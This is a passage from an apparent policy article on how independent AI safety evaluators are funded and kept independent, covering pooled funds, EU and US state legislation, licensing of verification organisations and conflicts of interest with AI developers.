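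- Rotation needs a supply of qualified replacements. With METR already short of researchers, a company might have to swap an experienced team for a weaker one.

A pooled fund would still be better than direct payment, because it would remove the most obvious pressure on an evaluator, but it would not give evaluators access. NDTV reports that experts doubt evaluators' independence partly because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out the reviews. A developer that could refuse access to an evaluator paid by the fund would keep much of its control.

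### Laws that create demand

Some governments are starting to require outside assessment or to recognise the people who do it. Koivula and Tlaie note that the EU's code of practice sets out situations in which developers need an independent assessment. The code creates demand for these assessments but doesn't establish a fund to pay for them.

In 2026, Illinois legislators considered a bill, HB 4705/SB 3261, that would go beyond earlier transparency laws by adding checks on whether companies follow their own safety policies. Transformer reported in April that AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, had endorsed it. Checking compliance differs from measuring a model's abilities because an auditor needs access to a company's records and staff, and may not need to run the model.

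California has concentrated on the evaluators. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, one setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state register of AI auditors. The idea for the verification organisations comes from the policy nonprofit Fathom, which wants governments to license them to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would give such organisations a federal role.

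Licensing evaluators doesn't fund them. If developers hire the licensed organisations themselves, the conflict of interest returns. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that evaluators who rely on large AI companies for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". He considers government oversight the remedy, since a regulator could revoke the licence of an evaluator that did so.

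Demand created by law could also favour companies over universities. A licensed evaluator would probably need secure offices, insurance and staff who can meet a launch date, which a business can provide more easily than a group of doctoral students can. Investors seem to expect this market to grow. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, raised $40 million in August 2026 and expanded from eight employees to about 30 during the year.
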